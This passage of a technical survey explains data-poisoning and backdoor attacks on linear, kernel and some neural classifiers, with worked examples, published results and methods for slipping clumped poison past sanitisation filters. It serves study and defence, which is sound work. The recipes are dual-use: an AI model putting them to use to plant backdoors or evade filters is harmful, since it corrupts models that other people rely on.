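An attacker who knows all the training data can calculate a suitable poisoning point directly. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a short argument for linear and logistic regression without a penalty. The attacker chooses the weights w* that the model should end up with, adds up the gradients of the clean losses at w*, and finds one extra point whose gradient cancels the total. Because the objective is convex, training on the clean data plus this point produces w*. To plant a backdoor, the attacker would choose weights close to those learned from clean data, but with a large weight on the trigger.

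For least squares, a suitable point always exists. Let g be the gradient that the new point must supply, using half the squared error as the loss. The point is then x = g with label y = w*·g − 1. In the ten-point example, suppose the attacker wants a slope of −0.5. The clean gradients add up to −15 there, so g is 15 and the label is −8.5. Training on all eleven points gives

(10 − 15 × 8.5)/(10 + 15²) = −117.5/235 = −0.5,

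as intended.

The solution uses a label that no classification dataset would contain. If the label must be +1 or −1, one point can cancel the clean gradients only when w*·g is at least −1/4. In the ten-point example, the slope therefore can't go below about −0.024, however long the poisoned point is.

One point cannot reach every target in logistic regression, although Hoang states that it can. Hoang's formula for the point produces the right gradient only when w*·g is zero, and no single point works when w*·g is below about −0.28. Lu, Kamath and Yu found the same limit for model-targeted poisoning.

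A backdoor can still work within this limit. In the spam example with logistic regression and C = 1, a single poisoned email can give the new word a weight of at most about 0.53, which is sufficient if the attacker can repeat the word often enough.

The calculation needs the gradient of every clean example, so most outsiders can't do it. Peinemann and colleagues avoid it by making the poison vector long enough to outweigh any possible effect of the clean data. Limits on feature values hinder both methods. Hoang notes that one poisoned image can't produce an arbitrary gradient when its pixels must stay between 0 and 255.

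When feature values are limited, an attacker may need several poisoned examples, but high dimensions still help. If the clean inputs point in random directions, their gradients mostly cancel, while the attacker can make all the poisoned inputs point the same way. Hoang estimates that in D dimensions each poisoned example can have about √D times as much influence as a clean one. By that estimate, an attacker could match the influence of the clean data in a 10,000-feature model with about 1% as many examples. Flipping labels gives no such advantage, because the attacker doesn't choose the direction of the inputs.

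### A few poisoned images, computed with a kernel

Real images have a limited range of pixel values, and an attacker usually wants a trigger that people won't notice. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, looked for the most effective poisoned images under these constraints. They aimed to attack neural networks but designed the poison for a kernel model, so their results cover both.

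The neural tangent kernel measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. The feature vector φ(x) lists how much the network's output on input x would change if each weight changed slightly on its own, and the kernel is the dot product of two such vectors. Training an infinitely wide network with squared loss is equivalent to linear regression on these features, though the equivalence is only approximate for an ordinary network.

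The advantage for the attacker is that kernel regression has an explicit solution. If K is the matrix of kernel values between training points and y the list of their labels, the prediction for a new input x is yᵀK⁻¹k(x), where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training points. The inner problem of the bilevel attack is then a formula that the attacker can differentiate, as in the ten-point example. The attack has three steps:

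1. Train the network on clean data and compute its kernel at the trained weights.
2. Add the trigger to every training image and pick the image that would help the backdoor most as poison. Repeat this until there are enough starting images.
3. Adjust the pixels of the chosen images by gradient steps.

Hayase and Oh tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and deer, with about 8,000 training images. The trigger was a faint pattern of vertical stripes, which should make the model label a truck as a deer. They compared their poison with the usual recipe, which adds the stripes to randomly chosen truck images and labels them as deer. These are the attack success rates on new images:

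| Poisoned images | Kernel model, designed poison | Network, designed poison | Network, usual recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

Without any poison, the network labelled 5.5% of the striped trucks as deer. The usual recipe needed 300 images to reach 89.3%, about what the designed poison achieved with 30.

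The kernel results are the most relevant to convex learners. Poisoning one image in about 8,000 let the attacker control the kernel classifier's predictions on 85% of triggered inputs. The neural network was harder to attack because the kernel only approximates its training. A single poisoned image lost almost all of its effect when the attack was transferred from the kernel to the network.

### Unused directions again

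The formula for kernel regression also explains why so few images are enough. Take the transformed poison φ(xₚ) and remove everything that combinations of clean training points can reproduce, leaving a remainder p. Do the same for a triggered input, leaving t. Adding the poison changes the model's score on the triggered input by

(p·t/‖p‖²) × (yₚ − f(xₚ)),

where yₚ is the poison's label and f(xₚ) is the score that the clean model gives it. In the spam example, p is 2u, t is 8u, and the clean score of the poison is 0. The formula gives (16/4) × 1 = 4, the same rise as before.

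Only the parts outside the span of the clean data matter. The network in this experiment has about 10 million weights, so its kernel has about 10 million dimensions, and 8,000 training images can span at most 8,000 of them. The training set therefore leaves nearly all of the dimensions unused, although new clean images may use some of them.

Because p appears squared in the denominator, a smaller remainder gives the poison more influence. The optimised images follow this pattern. The stripes were fainter in the poisons than in the triggered test images, and fainter still when the attacker had fewer poisons. Each poison was close to a real truck image but had the label "deer", so the model could fit both only by giving a large weight to the small difference between them. With more poisons, the stripes could be stronger because each poison had to cover fewer of the test images.

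This differs from the advice to make a poison long because the two attacks face different learners. The kernel regression here has no penalty and fits every training point exactly, so it will use as large a weight as a tiny difference requires. In an SVM with a penalty, shortening a poison in an unused direction increases the weight only until the length reaches 1/√C, after which the weight shrinks. Strong regularisation should therefore weaken poisons that rely on tiny differences, although Hayase and Oh did not test this on their kernel model. The best trigger depends on how the clean data are spread.

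### How much the attacker must know

The attack still works with less data, but not equally well. Using ten poisons, Hayase and Oh gave the attacker only part of the training and validation images and then trained the network on everything. The success rate was 96.3% with all the data, 94.7% with three quarters, 78.5% with half and 73.4% with a quarter. (The first figure is well above the 72.1% for ten poisons in the main experiment, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.)

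The attacker also needs a good model of the victim. In the main setting with ten poisons, the success rate was 72.1% using the trained network's kernel, 11.3% using an untrained network's kernel, and 23.1% using the kernel of an infinitely wide network. The latter two sets of poisons worked well on the kernels they were designed for, but not on the real network. Without the careful choice of starting images, the success rate was 12.0%, and without the gradient steps, it was 16.2%.

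The time needed to compute the kernel predictions grows with the cube of the number of training points, which limits the attack to fairly small datasets. The revised paper by Peinemann and colleagues instead extends the proof for a single long poison to wide neural networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The attacker again needs no individual training points, but must also know how sharply the network's output can change near the poison.

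### Kernels that fade with distance

Some kernel models are harder to backdoor with a few poisons. Hayase and Oh ran the same search against the Laplace kernel, whose value decreases with distance much like the RBF kernel's. Even with ten poisons, the backdoor worked on only 11% of the triggered training images, while one poison reached 100% with the neural tangent kernel. Both models had a clean accuracy of 93%.

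A small artificial dataset illustrates how the choice of kernel affects a backdoor. Each class forms a row of 201 points, one unit apart, and the two rows run side by side. The trigger moves a point by one unit in a third direction, along which the clean data do not vary. The attacker adds one poisoned point with a positive label near the middle of the negative row. With the Laplace kernel, the trigger changes the prediction for just one point, because the poison has almost no influence more than ten units away. With the neural tangent kernel, which grows with distance, the trigger works along the whole row. A linear classifier would behave the same way, because a weight on the third feature affects every input equally.

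With an RBF kernel, each training example mainly affects predictions for nearby inputs. This probably made the classifier easier to damage by flipping labels, but it should make a backdoor that works on all inputs harder to plant, since the attacker needs a poisoned example near every group of inputs that the trigger should affect.

The Laplace result is only modest evidence for this, because it comes from one pair of image classes and the search began from random images for both kernels. In the neural network experiments, the attack failed without carefully chosen starting images, so better starting images might also have led to stronger poison for the Laplace kernel.

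## What decides how strongly a model learns a backdoor?

The same poisoned data can plant a working backdoor in one linear classifier and fail in another. In the spam example, an SVM with C = 1 gives the made-up word a weight of 0.5. With stronger regularisation (C = 0.1), the weight is only 0.2, and eight copies of the word raise a message's score by 1.6 instead of 4. A spam message that starts at −3 then stays in the spam folder. The number of poisoned examples, the size of the trigger and the spread of the clean data also affect how strongly the model learns the backdoor.

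### Turning up the poison

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measure how readily a classifier learns a backdoor by giving the poisoned data more and more weight. For a weight β between 0 and 1, the learner finds the parameters w*(β) that minimise

L(D, w) + β L(P, w) + λΩ(w).

L(D, w) is the total loss on the clean training data, L(P, w) is the total loss on the poisoned data, and Ω(w) is the penalty. At β = 0 the classifier is clean, and at β = 1 it has trained on the poisoned data in the ordinary way. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs, paired with the attacker's label, changes with β. If this loss drops quickly as β increases, the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poisoned data has little weight.

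The slope of the curve at β = 0 is an influence function, added up over all the poisoned training points and triggered test inputs:

dL(T)/dβ = −∇L(T) · H⁻¹ ∇L(P).

L(T) is the loss on the triggered test inputs, H is the Hessian of the training objective, and everything takes its value at the clean weights. Because the slope can be any size, Cinà and colleagues rescale it to

θ = −(2/π) arctan(dL(T)/dβ),

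which lies between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means that the classifier hardly responds to the poison, and a value near 1 means that it learns the backdoor very quickly.

In the spam example with C = 1, the weight a of the new word minimises ½a² + β max(0, 1 − 2a). The solution is a = 2β, until a reaches 0.5. The hinge loss on the triggered spam message is therefore 4 − 16β, which reaches zero at β = 0.25, and θ is 0.96. With C = 0.1, the loss is 4 − 1.6β and θ is 0.64. Even at β = 1 the loss is still 2.4, because the message's score has only risen to −1.4. (This keeps the message's clean score at −3. In practice, stronger regularisation would usually move that score towards zero too, which helps the attacker.)

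The slope describes only the start of the curve. A straight line with slope −16 would give a loss of −12 at β = 1, but hinge loss can't be negative. So θ is better for ranking classifiers than for predicting success rates. It takes little computation because it needs only the clean model, with no retraining on poisoned data. A defender could use it to compare many values of λ, but would have to guess the trigger first.

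### What makes the curve steeper

Cinà and colleagues tested four convex learners: a linear SVM, logistic regression, a ridge classifier and an SVM with an RBF kernel. They trained each one on 1,500 images to distinguish two classes. The main pairs were 7s and 1s from MNIST, aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, and trucks and tench (a fish) from Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes. Six other pairs gave similar results. The classifiers used raw pixels on MNIST and features from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on the other datasets.

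The trigger was a random patch in the lower right corner, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and 8 × 8 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, it was a pattern covering the whole image. In most experiments, 10% of the training images carried a trigger and a false label. Each class had its own trigger, because one trigger can't make a linear classifier swap two classes. Adding a fixed vector to the inputs shifts all their scores by the same amount, so it can only push them towards one class.

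The backdoor learning curves became steeper as the poisoning fraction rose from 1% to 10% and then 20%. They also became steeper when the patch doubled in width and height, or when the Imagenette pattern became more visible. Stronger regularisation made them flatter. When regularisation was weak enough, the loss on clean images hardly changed, even at high poisoning fractions.

The width of the RBF kernel also matters. A small γ makes the kernel wide, so distant points still count as similar. Reducing γ made the curves flatter and raised the test loss, even though a wide kernel should help a trigger work on many different inputs. Reducing γ also strengthens regularisation. When γ is very small, the RBF kernel is close to a constant plus the dot product multiplied by a factor proportional to γ, so the SVM behaves like a linear one with a much smaller C. At γ = 0.0005, the smallest value for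 MNIST, the effective C is lower by a factor of a thousand or more.

A narrow kernel also gives less protection at 10% poison than it did against a handful of poisoned images. The training set now contains about 150 poisoned images, so many triggered test images will have one nearby.

### Accurate on clean data, deaf to the trigger

Some settings combined high accuracy on clean images with a low success rate for the backdoor. Strong regularisation reduced clean accuracy only slightly on these tasks. In the first version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 10,000 for the linear models, and clean accuracy stayed above 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, except for an RBF SVM, which dropped to 75%. In a workshop version, they found that the backdoor's success rate against an RBF SVM on CIFAR-10 rose roughly in line with the slope θ.

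The paper contradicts itself about how strongly these robust settings regularise the model. One sentence places them among weakly regularised models in the linear case, but another passage recommends as much regularisation as acceptable accuracy allows. The learning curves support the recommendation. Cinà and colleagues define λ as 1/C, so a smaller λ means weaker regularisation, and the curves fall faster when λ is smaller. The spam example shows the same pattern. The workshop version also describes small values of λ as strong regularisation, which suggests that λ and C were mixed up in places.

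A setting is robust only to a particular attack. Larger or more visible triggers left fewer settings that were both accurate and robust. In the spam example with C = 0.1, the attacker can write the made-up word 16 times instead of eight, which raises the score to 0.2 and gets the message through. Strong regularisation is most useful when something else limits the size of the trigger.

### How the weights change

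Cinà and colleagues also tracked how the classifier's weights change as β rises. They used two measures,

ρ = ‖w(β)‖ and ν = ½(1 − cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the clean weights and the current ones. The value of ν is 0 if the direction hasn't changed, ½ if the two are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite.

In the linear models, the weights grew longer as the models learned the backdoor, as expected when the trigger lies in an unused direction. If the clean weights in the spam example have length 1, the backdoor adds a weight of 0.5 at right angles to them. The length grows to √1.25, or about 1.12, but the weights turn only slightly (ν is 0.05), which is enough to plant the backdoor.

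Learning the backdoor did not always increase a model's weights. The classifiers for 5s and 2s already had large weights before the attack, and these did not grow. An RBF SVM with a narrow kernel and weak regularisation could also learn the backdoor without larger weights. With a wide kernel, it behaved more like the linear models. Strong regularisation makes backdoors harder to learn because it penalises the extra weight.

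In a linear classifier that works on pixels, each weight belongs to one pixel, so the weights can be drawn as an image. For the SVM that separates 7s from 1s, the poisoned model had large weights in the lower right corner, where the trigger was, while the clean model did not. For CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues drew the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel and again found large values in that corner. They left out the Imagenette trigger because a pattern spread over the whole image is harder to see in such a map.

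They also used influence functions to find the seven training images that most influenced a randomly chosen test image. For the more flexible classifiers, many of the seven contained the trigger, while for the less flexible ones they did not. This fits the other results but is weak evidence, because it covers only one test image per classifier and the λ values given for the two groups are reversed, with the smaller ones assigned to the less flexible models.

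### When a stronger trigger backfires

Cinà and colleagues enlarged the trigger in the training images and the test images together. In practice, the attacker may have more freedom with the training data. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't make it very large, but can use a more intense version of the same pattern in the poisoned training images. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies how strong the trigger should be in training when its strength at test time is fixed.

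The clean data come from two equally common classes. Inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, with mean μ for the positive class, mean −μ for the negative class and the same covariance matrix Σ for both. The attacker takes negative examples that make up a share ε of the training set, adds the vector sv to each and relabels them as positive. The direction v has length 1, so s is the trigger strength in training. At test time, the attacker adds tv. The learner fits no offset, and the number of features p grows in proportion to the number of training examples n.

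A triggered negative input has an average score of t(v·w) − μ·w. If σ is the spread of the scores within a class, then

clean accuracy = Φ(μ·w/σ),
attack success rate = Φ((t(v·w) − μ·w)/σ).

The attacker therefore wants v·w, the weight along the trigger, to be large. For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues found an exact formula in the limit of large n and p. If the trigger is nearly at right angles to the class mean, as a random direction would be, the weight along the trigger has the form

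v·w = As/(B + Ds²),

where A, B and D are positive and don't depend on s. For small s, the weight grows in proportion to s. For large s, it shrinks like 1/s. In between there is a single peak.

The position of the peak is simplest when μ and v are perpendicular and each is an eigenvector of Σ, with variances V₁ along μ and V₂ along v. The best training strength s* then satisfies

s*² = (λ + τV₁ + τ‖μ‖²)(λ + τV₂) / [τε(λ + τV₁ + τ(1 − ε)‖μ‖²)].

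The number τ adjusts for the limited amount of data. It is close to 1 when there are many more examples than features, and smaller otherwise. If the variance is 1 in every direction, τ solves the equation

τ = 1/(1 + (p/n)/(λ + τ)).

Suppose there are as many features as examples, λ = 0.5, the variance is 1 in every direction and μ has length 1. The equation then gives τ = 0.5, and the formula for the peak reduces to s*² = 6/(ε(3 − ε)). The best trigger strength falls from about 6.4 at a poisoning fraction of 5% to about 3.3 at 20%, because more poisoned examples can produce the same total pull with a weaker trigger.

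The theory also gives the accuracy and success rates for this example. With 5% poison, they are:

| Training strength s | Clean accuracy | Attack success, test strength 5 | Attack success, test strength s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 56.9% | 45.3% |
| 6.4 | 71.5% | 64.7% | 73.8% |
| 20 | 72.4% | 48.5% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 72.7% | 36.0% | 96.7% |

Without poisoned training data, the classifier has a clean accuracy of 73.0%. It misclassifies 27.0% of negative inputs, and adding the trigger does not change that rate. When the trigger strength at test time is fixed at 5, the attack works best with a training trigger strength of about 6.4 and loses most of its effect at a training strength of 50.

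The peak arises because the learner needs only a small weight to fit a poisoned example with a strong trigger. With squared loss, the target score is 1, so doubling a strong trigger roughly halves the weight needed to reach it. With logistic loss, an example that is already well classified has very little effect on the weights. Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight along the trigger also peaks for logistic loss, then falls to zero at least as fast as (log s)/s as the trigger strength s grows. Their proofs assume a strictly convex loss, which excludes the SVM's hinge loss, but in the one-poison attack on an SVM the weight also peaks and then falls as the poison gets longer.

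That attack can still use an extremely long poison because the attacker can use an even longer trigger at test time. The last column of the table shows what happens when the test trigger grows along with the training trigger. The weight still shrinks, but its product with the test trigger does not. The average score of triggered inputs rises towards +1, and the success rate never falls. An attacker who can't strengthen the trigger at test time has to choose the training strength more carefully.

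### Why clean accuracy recovers

In the table, clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. A poisoned example with a weak trigger is nearly an ordinary negative example with the wrong label. To fit it, the learner has to reduce the weight along the class mean, which also makes clean inputs harder to classify. If the trigger is strong, the learner can fit the example using the trigger alone and leave the other weights mostly unchanged.

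A smaller weight along the mean lowers accuracy because training data is limited. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any predictions. With unlimited data and a strong trigger, nearly all of the weight vector would lie in the useful direction, so only its length would change and accuracy would stay the same. With limited data, the weights also contain random errors from the particular training sample. These errors don't shrink in proportion to the useful part, so they become relatively larger when it shrinks. Flynn and colleagues estimated that such errors account for about 20% of the variance of the scores in a logistic regression on CIFAR-10, which had roughly one feature for every three training images.

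A strong training trigger therefore helps an attacker stay hidden from accuracy tests. In the example, though, raising s from 6.4 to 50 improves accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points and lowers the attack's success rate by 29 points at a fixed test strength. It also makes the poisoned examples easier to spot, because they become unusually long inputs.

### Directions in which the data hardly vary

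A trigger of a given strength works best in a direction where the clean data vary little. In such a direction, the learner can increase the weight without adding much noise to the clean scores, so there is less to stop it. For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues show that the weight along the trigger depends on its direction only through

v · (λI + τΣ)⁻¹v,

where I is the identity matrix. This is largest when v is the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest variance. An entirely unused direction, such as a made-up word, is the extreme case, with a variance of zero.

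In the example with 5% poison, reducing the variance along the trigger from 1 to 0.1 raises the peak weight from 0.104 to 0.140 and moves the peak from a strength of 6.4 to 4.7. The strong penalty, λ = 0.5, limits this difference because it keeps the weight small even in directions where the data vary little. When λ is small, the choice of direction matters much more.

An attacker needs some knowledge of the data to find such a direction, as Peinemann and colleagues did in their experiments. A corner patch can be chosen without any, but it may not be close to the best direction.

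### Tests on real images

Real images don't follow a normal distribution, so Flynn and colleagues compared the theory with logistic regression on CIFAR-10. They trained the classifier to tell aeroplanes from cars using about 9,600 images with 3,072 pixel values each. Poisoned aeroplanes labelled as cars made up 5% of the training data. The trigger brightened a 2 × 2 patch in the top left corner. Its strength ranged from 0 to 1.5 in training and was 0.5 at test time. A strength of 0.5 changes each of the 12 values in the patch by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

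Over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while attack success rose and then fell. The results closely matched both the theoretical curves and the results for artificial data drawn from normal distributions with the same means and covariance. For this task at least, the means and covariance are enough to predict most of the backdoor's behavior.

The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with ResNet-18, a neural network with 18 layers, so the peak is not limited to convex learners. When 20 eigenvectors of the image covariance were tested as trigger directions, the attack worked best in those with low variance. The theory doesn't cover neural networks, and these tests used one pair of classes, so it remains unclear how general the pattern is.

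### Neural networks need less poison or a weaker trigger

Cinà and colleagues also tested two neural networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50, on all ten Imagenette classes.

| Network | Epochs | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 15% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% | 97.4% |
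| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% | 98.8% |

The attack was more successful with a larger network and with longer training, much as it is with weaker regularisation in a convex learner. Influence functions are unstable for deep networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope θ by training with a small β. But the slope barely distinguished the networks. At β = 0.01, it was above 0.995 for every network, whether the attack succeeded 42% or 95% of the time. The tasks also differed between the convex learners and the networks, so the figures don't show which type of model is more vulnerable.

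Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, compare trigger strength and poisoning fraction more directly, asking how strong a trigger must be to reach a given success rate as the fraction shrinks. The data again come from two normal distributions, but the supply is unlimited, the model is trained with squared loss and no penalty, and the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time.

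For a linear classifier, the attack's success provably depends on the poison fraction ε and trigger strength s only through the product εs², provided that poison is rare and the trigger is at right angles to the class mean (after rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction). Poisoning gives the trigger a weight roughly proportional to εs, and applying the trigger at test time multiplies this weight by s again. An attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong. This matches the rule for an SVM with an unused direction, where the poison is fully fitted once εr² reaches λ.

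The attack's success rate stays below 100% because some inputs lie so far inside their own class that even a very strong trigger doesn't move them across the boundary. The trigger needs the least strength in directions with little variance, as in the theory of Flynn and colleagues. Seddik and Seddik say it needs the least strength in high-variance directions, but their formula implies the opposite.

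They then add one quadratic term to the linear classifier:

f(x) = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c.

If u points along the trigger in the rescaled data, this term can detect the trigger. Poisoning makes b proportional to εs², and a triggered input multiplies it by another factor of s². The attack's success therefore depends on εs⁴, so with 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong to have the same effect.

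The difference is large when poison is rare. For a task with 93% clean accuracy and a target success rate of 90%, the formulas give these trigger strengths, measured in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger:

| Poisoning fraction ε | Linear classifier | With the quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.005% | 251 | 19 |

A neural network can learn features that respond to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik represent this by setting u to the best possible direction in advance, which favours the attacker. When they trained u along with the other parameters, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They also found that networks that could adapt their features needed a weaker trigger than networks whose features stayed almost fixed. This held at every poisoning fraction they tested, on artificial data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

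Seddik and Seddik prove that a single quadratic term with a fixed random direction adds almost nothing in high dimensions, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the trigger. They present the linear result as a guide to all models with fixed features, including kernel classifiers, but a kernel classifier may use a huge number of fixed features at once, which their proof does not cover. A quadratic kernel, for instance, contains the product of every pair of inputs, and a weighted sum of these products can form (u·x)² for any direction u. With enough data and weak regularisation, such a classifier might be able to build the same trigger detector by solving a convex problem, without learning any features.

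## Can poisoned points be found and removed before training?

Many poisoning attacks rely on training points that look strange. In the ten-point example, a single point at x = 11 with label −1 reverses the classifier, although every clean point with that label lies at x = −1. Suppose the learner deletes every point more than 2 away from the centre of its class, a kind of screening usually called data sanitisation. The most harmful point that can remain is then at x = 1 with label −1, and the attacker needs eleven of those to reverse the classifier.

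### What the filters look for

A filter scores each training point and deletes the highest-scoring points, often a fixed share such as 5% of each class. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests the first five filters in this table and describes the last one, which Nelson and colleagues proposed in 2008.

| Filter | What it measures | What it assumes about poison |
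|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Distance from the centre of the point's class | It lies far from its class |
| Slab | The same distance, but only along the line between the two class centres | It lies far out in the direction that separates the classes |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | It is isolated |
| Low-rank | Distance from a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the variation in the data | It combines features in ways that clean data don't |
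| Training loss | Loss after training on all the data | The model can't fit it |
| Reject on negative impact (RONI) | How much a model trained on trusted data suffers when the point joins that data | It does visible harm on its own |

The assumption behind RONI fails in the ten-point example. With the ten clean points as trusted data, one flipped point causes no errors, so a test based on accuracy accepts it. The test examines each point separately, so it accepts the other ten flipped points as well. RONI also requires trusted data, and Koh and colleagues point out that a learner with plenty of it could train on that instead.

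A filter can appear very effective when the attacker does not try to evade it. Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, observed that poisoned points from the 2012 gradient attack on SVMs tend to lie among clean points with the opposite label. Their filter first clusters the training points by their features. It then adds the label as an extra feature with a large weight, which moves a mislabelled point far from the rest of its cluster, and deletes points whose average distance to the others is unusually large. They tested it on a linear SVM that distinguishes 0s from 1s, using 2,500 clean digits. With poison equal to 5% of the clean data, accuracy was 85.1% without the filter and 99.0% with it. On clean data, the filter lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

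Laishram and Phoha did not test an attacker who anticipates the filter, and they knew of no attack that could both evade a filter and poison a model. The filter compares each point only with others in its cluster, so a tight clump of poisoned points with the same label could form its own cluster, get very low scores and escape removal.

### A bound on every attack that passes the filter

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for a bound on the damage from any poison that passes a given filter. Let F be the set of labelled points that the filter accepts, ε the amount of poison relative to the clean data, and L(w) the average loss of a model with weights w on the clean data. The argument is the same as for the bound that Suya and colleagues used to compare datasets, with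 two changes. Any model w can take the place of the clean model, and each poisoned point counts at the highest loss of any point in F. With enough data and suitable regularisation, the poisoned model's test loss is close to its loss on the clean training data, so it is at most about

U(w) = L(w) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(w; x, y).

This holds for every w, so the w that minimizes U(w) gives the best bound. The bound is approximate because test loss and training loss differ somewhat, and because the argument assumes the filter removes too little clean data to change the model much.

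The ten-point example gives a simple bound on the clean loss for an SVM without a penalty or offset. Suppose the filter accepts inputs of length at most 1 and the attacker adds three points, so that ε = 0.3. For w between 0 and 1, the average clean loss is 1 − w, and the worst point the filter accepts is (1, −1), with a loss of 1 + w. The sum (1 − w) + 0.3(1 + w) is smallest at w = 1, where it equals 0.6, so three points that pass the filter cannot push the average clean loss above 0.6.

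Three flipped points leave the weight at 1, and the classifier labels every clean point correctly, so the actual damage is zero. The whole 0.6 is loss on the poisoned points, which the bound includes as if it were damage. The bound is close to the actual damage only when the model fits the poisoned points well.

If the filter instead accepts inputs up to length 11 and the attacker adds one point, the smallest value of U is 1.1. This is high enough to allow errors on all ten clean points, and adding one point at x = 11 causes all ten errors.

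### Computing the bound and an attack together

U is convex in w, whatever the shape of F, so a simple iterative search can minimise it. Steinhardt and colleagues start from w = 0 and repeat three steps, once for each poisoned point the attacker may add:

1. Find the acceptable point with the highest loss on the current model.
2. Calculate U for the current model and keep the lowest value so far.
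3. Save the point as part of the attack, then move w a small step in the direction that lowers U.

For an SVM with the sphere and slab filters, the first step is to minimise y(w·x) under a few simple constraints, which standard software does quickly. When the search ends, the lowest U is the upper bound and the saved points form an attack.

The attack comes close to the bound because the search is an online learning algorithm. The total training loss under the attack, divided by the amount of clean data, is below the bound by at most the algorithm's average regret. With a suitable algorithm, this regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. On a large dataset, the attack is therefore nearly the best possible at raising the total loss. It may not be the best at raising test error, because the total includes the loss on the poisoned points.

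Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a fixed filter, one that the poison can't influence. It combined the sphere and slab filters and used the true class centres, which no real learner knows. On the 1-versus-7 digits and the Dogfish photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried pushed an SVM's test error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. Their bounds guaranteed that no attack could push it above about 7% on the digits or 10% on Dogfish. A gradient attack did less damage than their new attack, apparently because it got stuck at local optima, and flipping labels did even less.

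The same filter gave much weaker protection on text. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 distinct words, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Enron, with 4,137 emails, was also much easier to attack than the image datasets. Word counts in poisoned text must be whole numbers, which makes the worst point hard to find. Dropping that requirement still gives a valid upper bound on the damage, but on both text datasets the bound was well above what the best attack achieved. The protection was probably weak because most words are only slightly related to the class. They give the attacker more room to place poisoned points without moving the class centres further apart, as the low Sep/Size of the spam data also suggests.

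Calculating the bound requires clean data, which a learner under attack doesn't have, so the bound is mainly useful for comparing filters on known datasets before deploying them.

### When the poison moves the filter

A real learner has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. Suppose poison makes up a share q of one class and all of it lies at one point, a distance t from the clean centre. The estimated centre then moves qt towards the poison, so the distance between them shrinks to (1 − q)t. A sphere filter of radius r therefore accepts poison up to r/(1 − q) from the clean centre.

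If the two classes are the same size and the attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the clean data, all to one class, q is about 0.057 and the attacker gains 6% in distance. If the poison equals 30% of the clean data, q is 0.375 and the gain is 60%. The slab filter has a further weakness, because moving one centre also rotates the line along which the filter measures distance.

The experiments match this calculation. With estimated centres, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the digits and Dogfish when the poison was at most 5% of the clean data. At 30%, their attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The fixed filter had kept the error on the digits below 7%. The attack rotated the slab so far that the filter accepted poison on the far side of the opposite class.

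They computed these attacks with a more complex method, since the search above needs a fixed set of acceptable points. When the poison can change that set, the attack is no longer guaranteed to match the bound.

### Why a clump of poison survives

The attacks in the 2018 paper succeed with only 3% poisoned data, which hardly moves the class centres. Koh and colleagues divide the filters into two groups and evade each group differently.

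The nearest-neighbour, low-rank and loss filters adapt closely to the training data, so a cluster of poisoned points can look normal. Six identical points each have five neighbours at distance zero, so none of them looks isolated. A large enough cluster also accounts for much of the variation in its own direction, so the low-rank subspace tilts to include it. And because a model that fits one point in the cluster fits them all, fitting them reduces the total training loss more than fitting a single outlier would.

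The sphere and slab filters depend on class averages, which a small clump of poisoned points can't move far. The attacker treats the filter as a constraint and searches for the most harmful points that satisfy it. Those points will pass if the filter is nearly the same after poisoning as before.

Koh and colleagues prove that clumped points can do as much damage as spread-out ones to two-class SVMs and logistic regression, provided the filter accepts a fixed, convex set of inputs for each class. Any model that the attacker can produce with some number of poisoned points can also be produced with the same number or fewer, placed at just two locations, one for each label.

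For the hinge loss the reason is simple. A point that violates the margin contributes −yx to the gradient, so several such points with the same label have the same total effect as equally many copies of their average. The average also violates the margin, and it passes the filter because the accepted set is convex. (The theorem allows fractional copies, which a real attacker has to round.)

A learner could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. On text, the copies already differ because the attack rounds the word counts to whole numbers.

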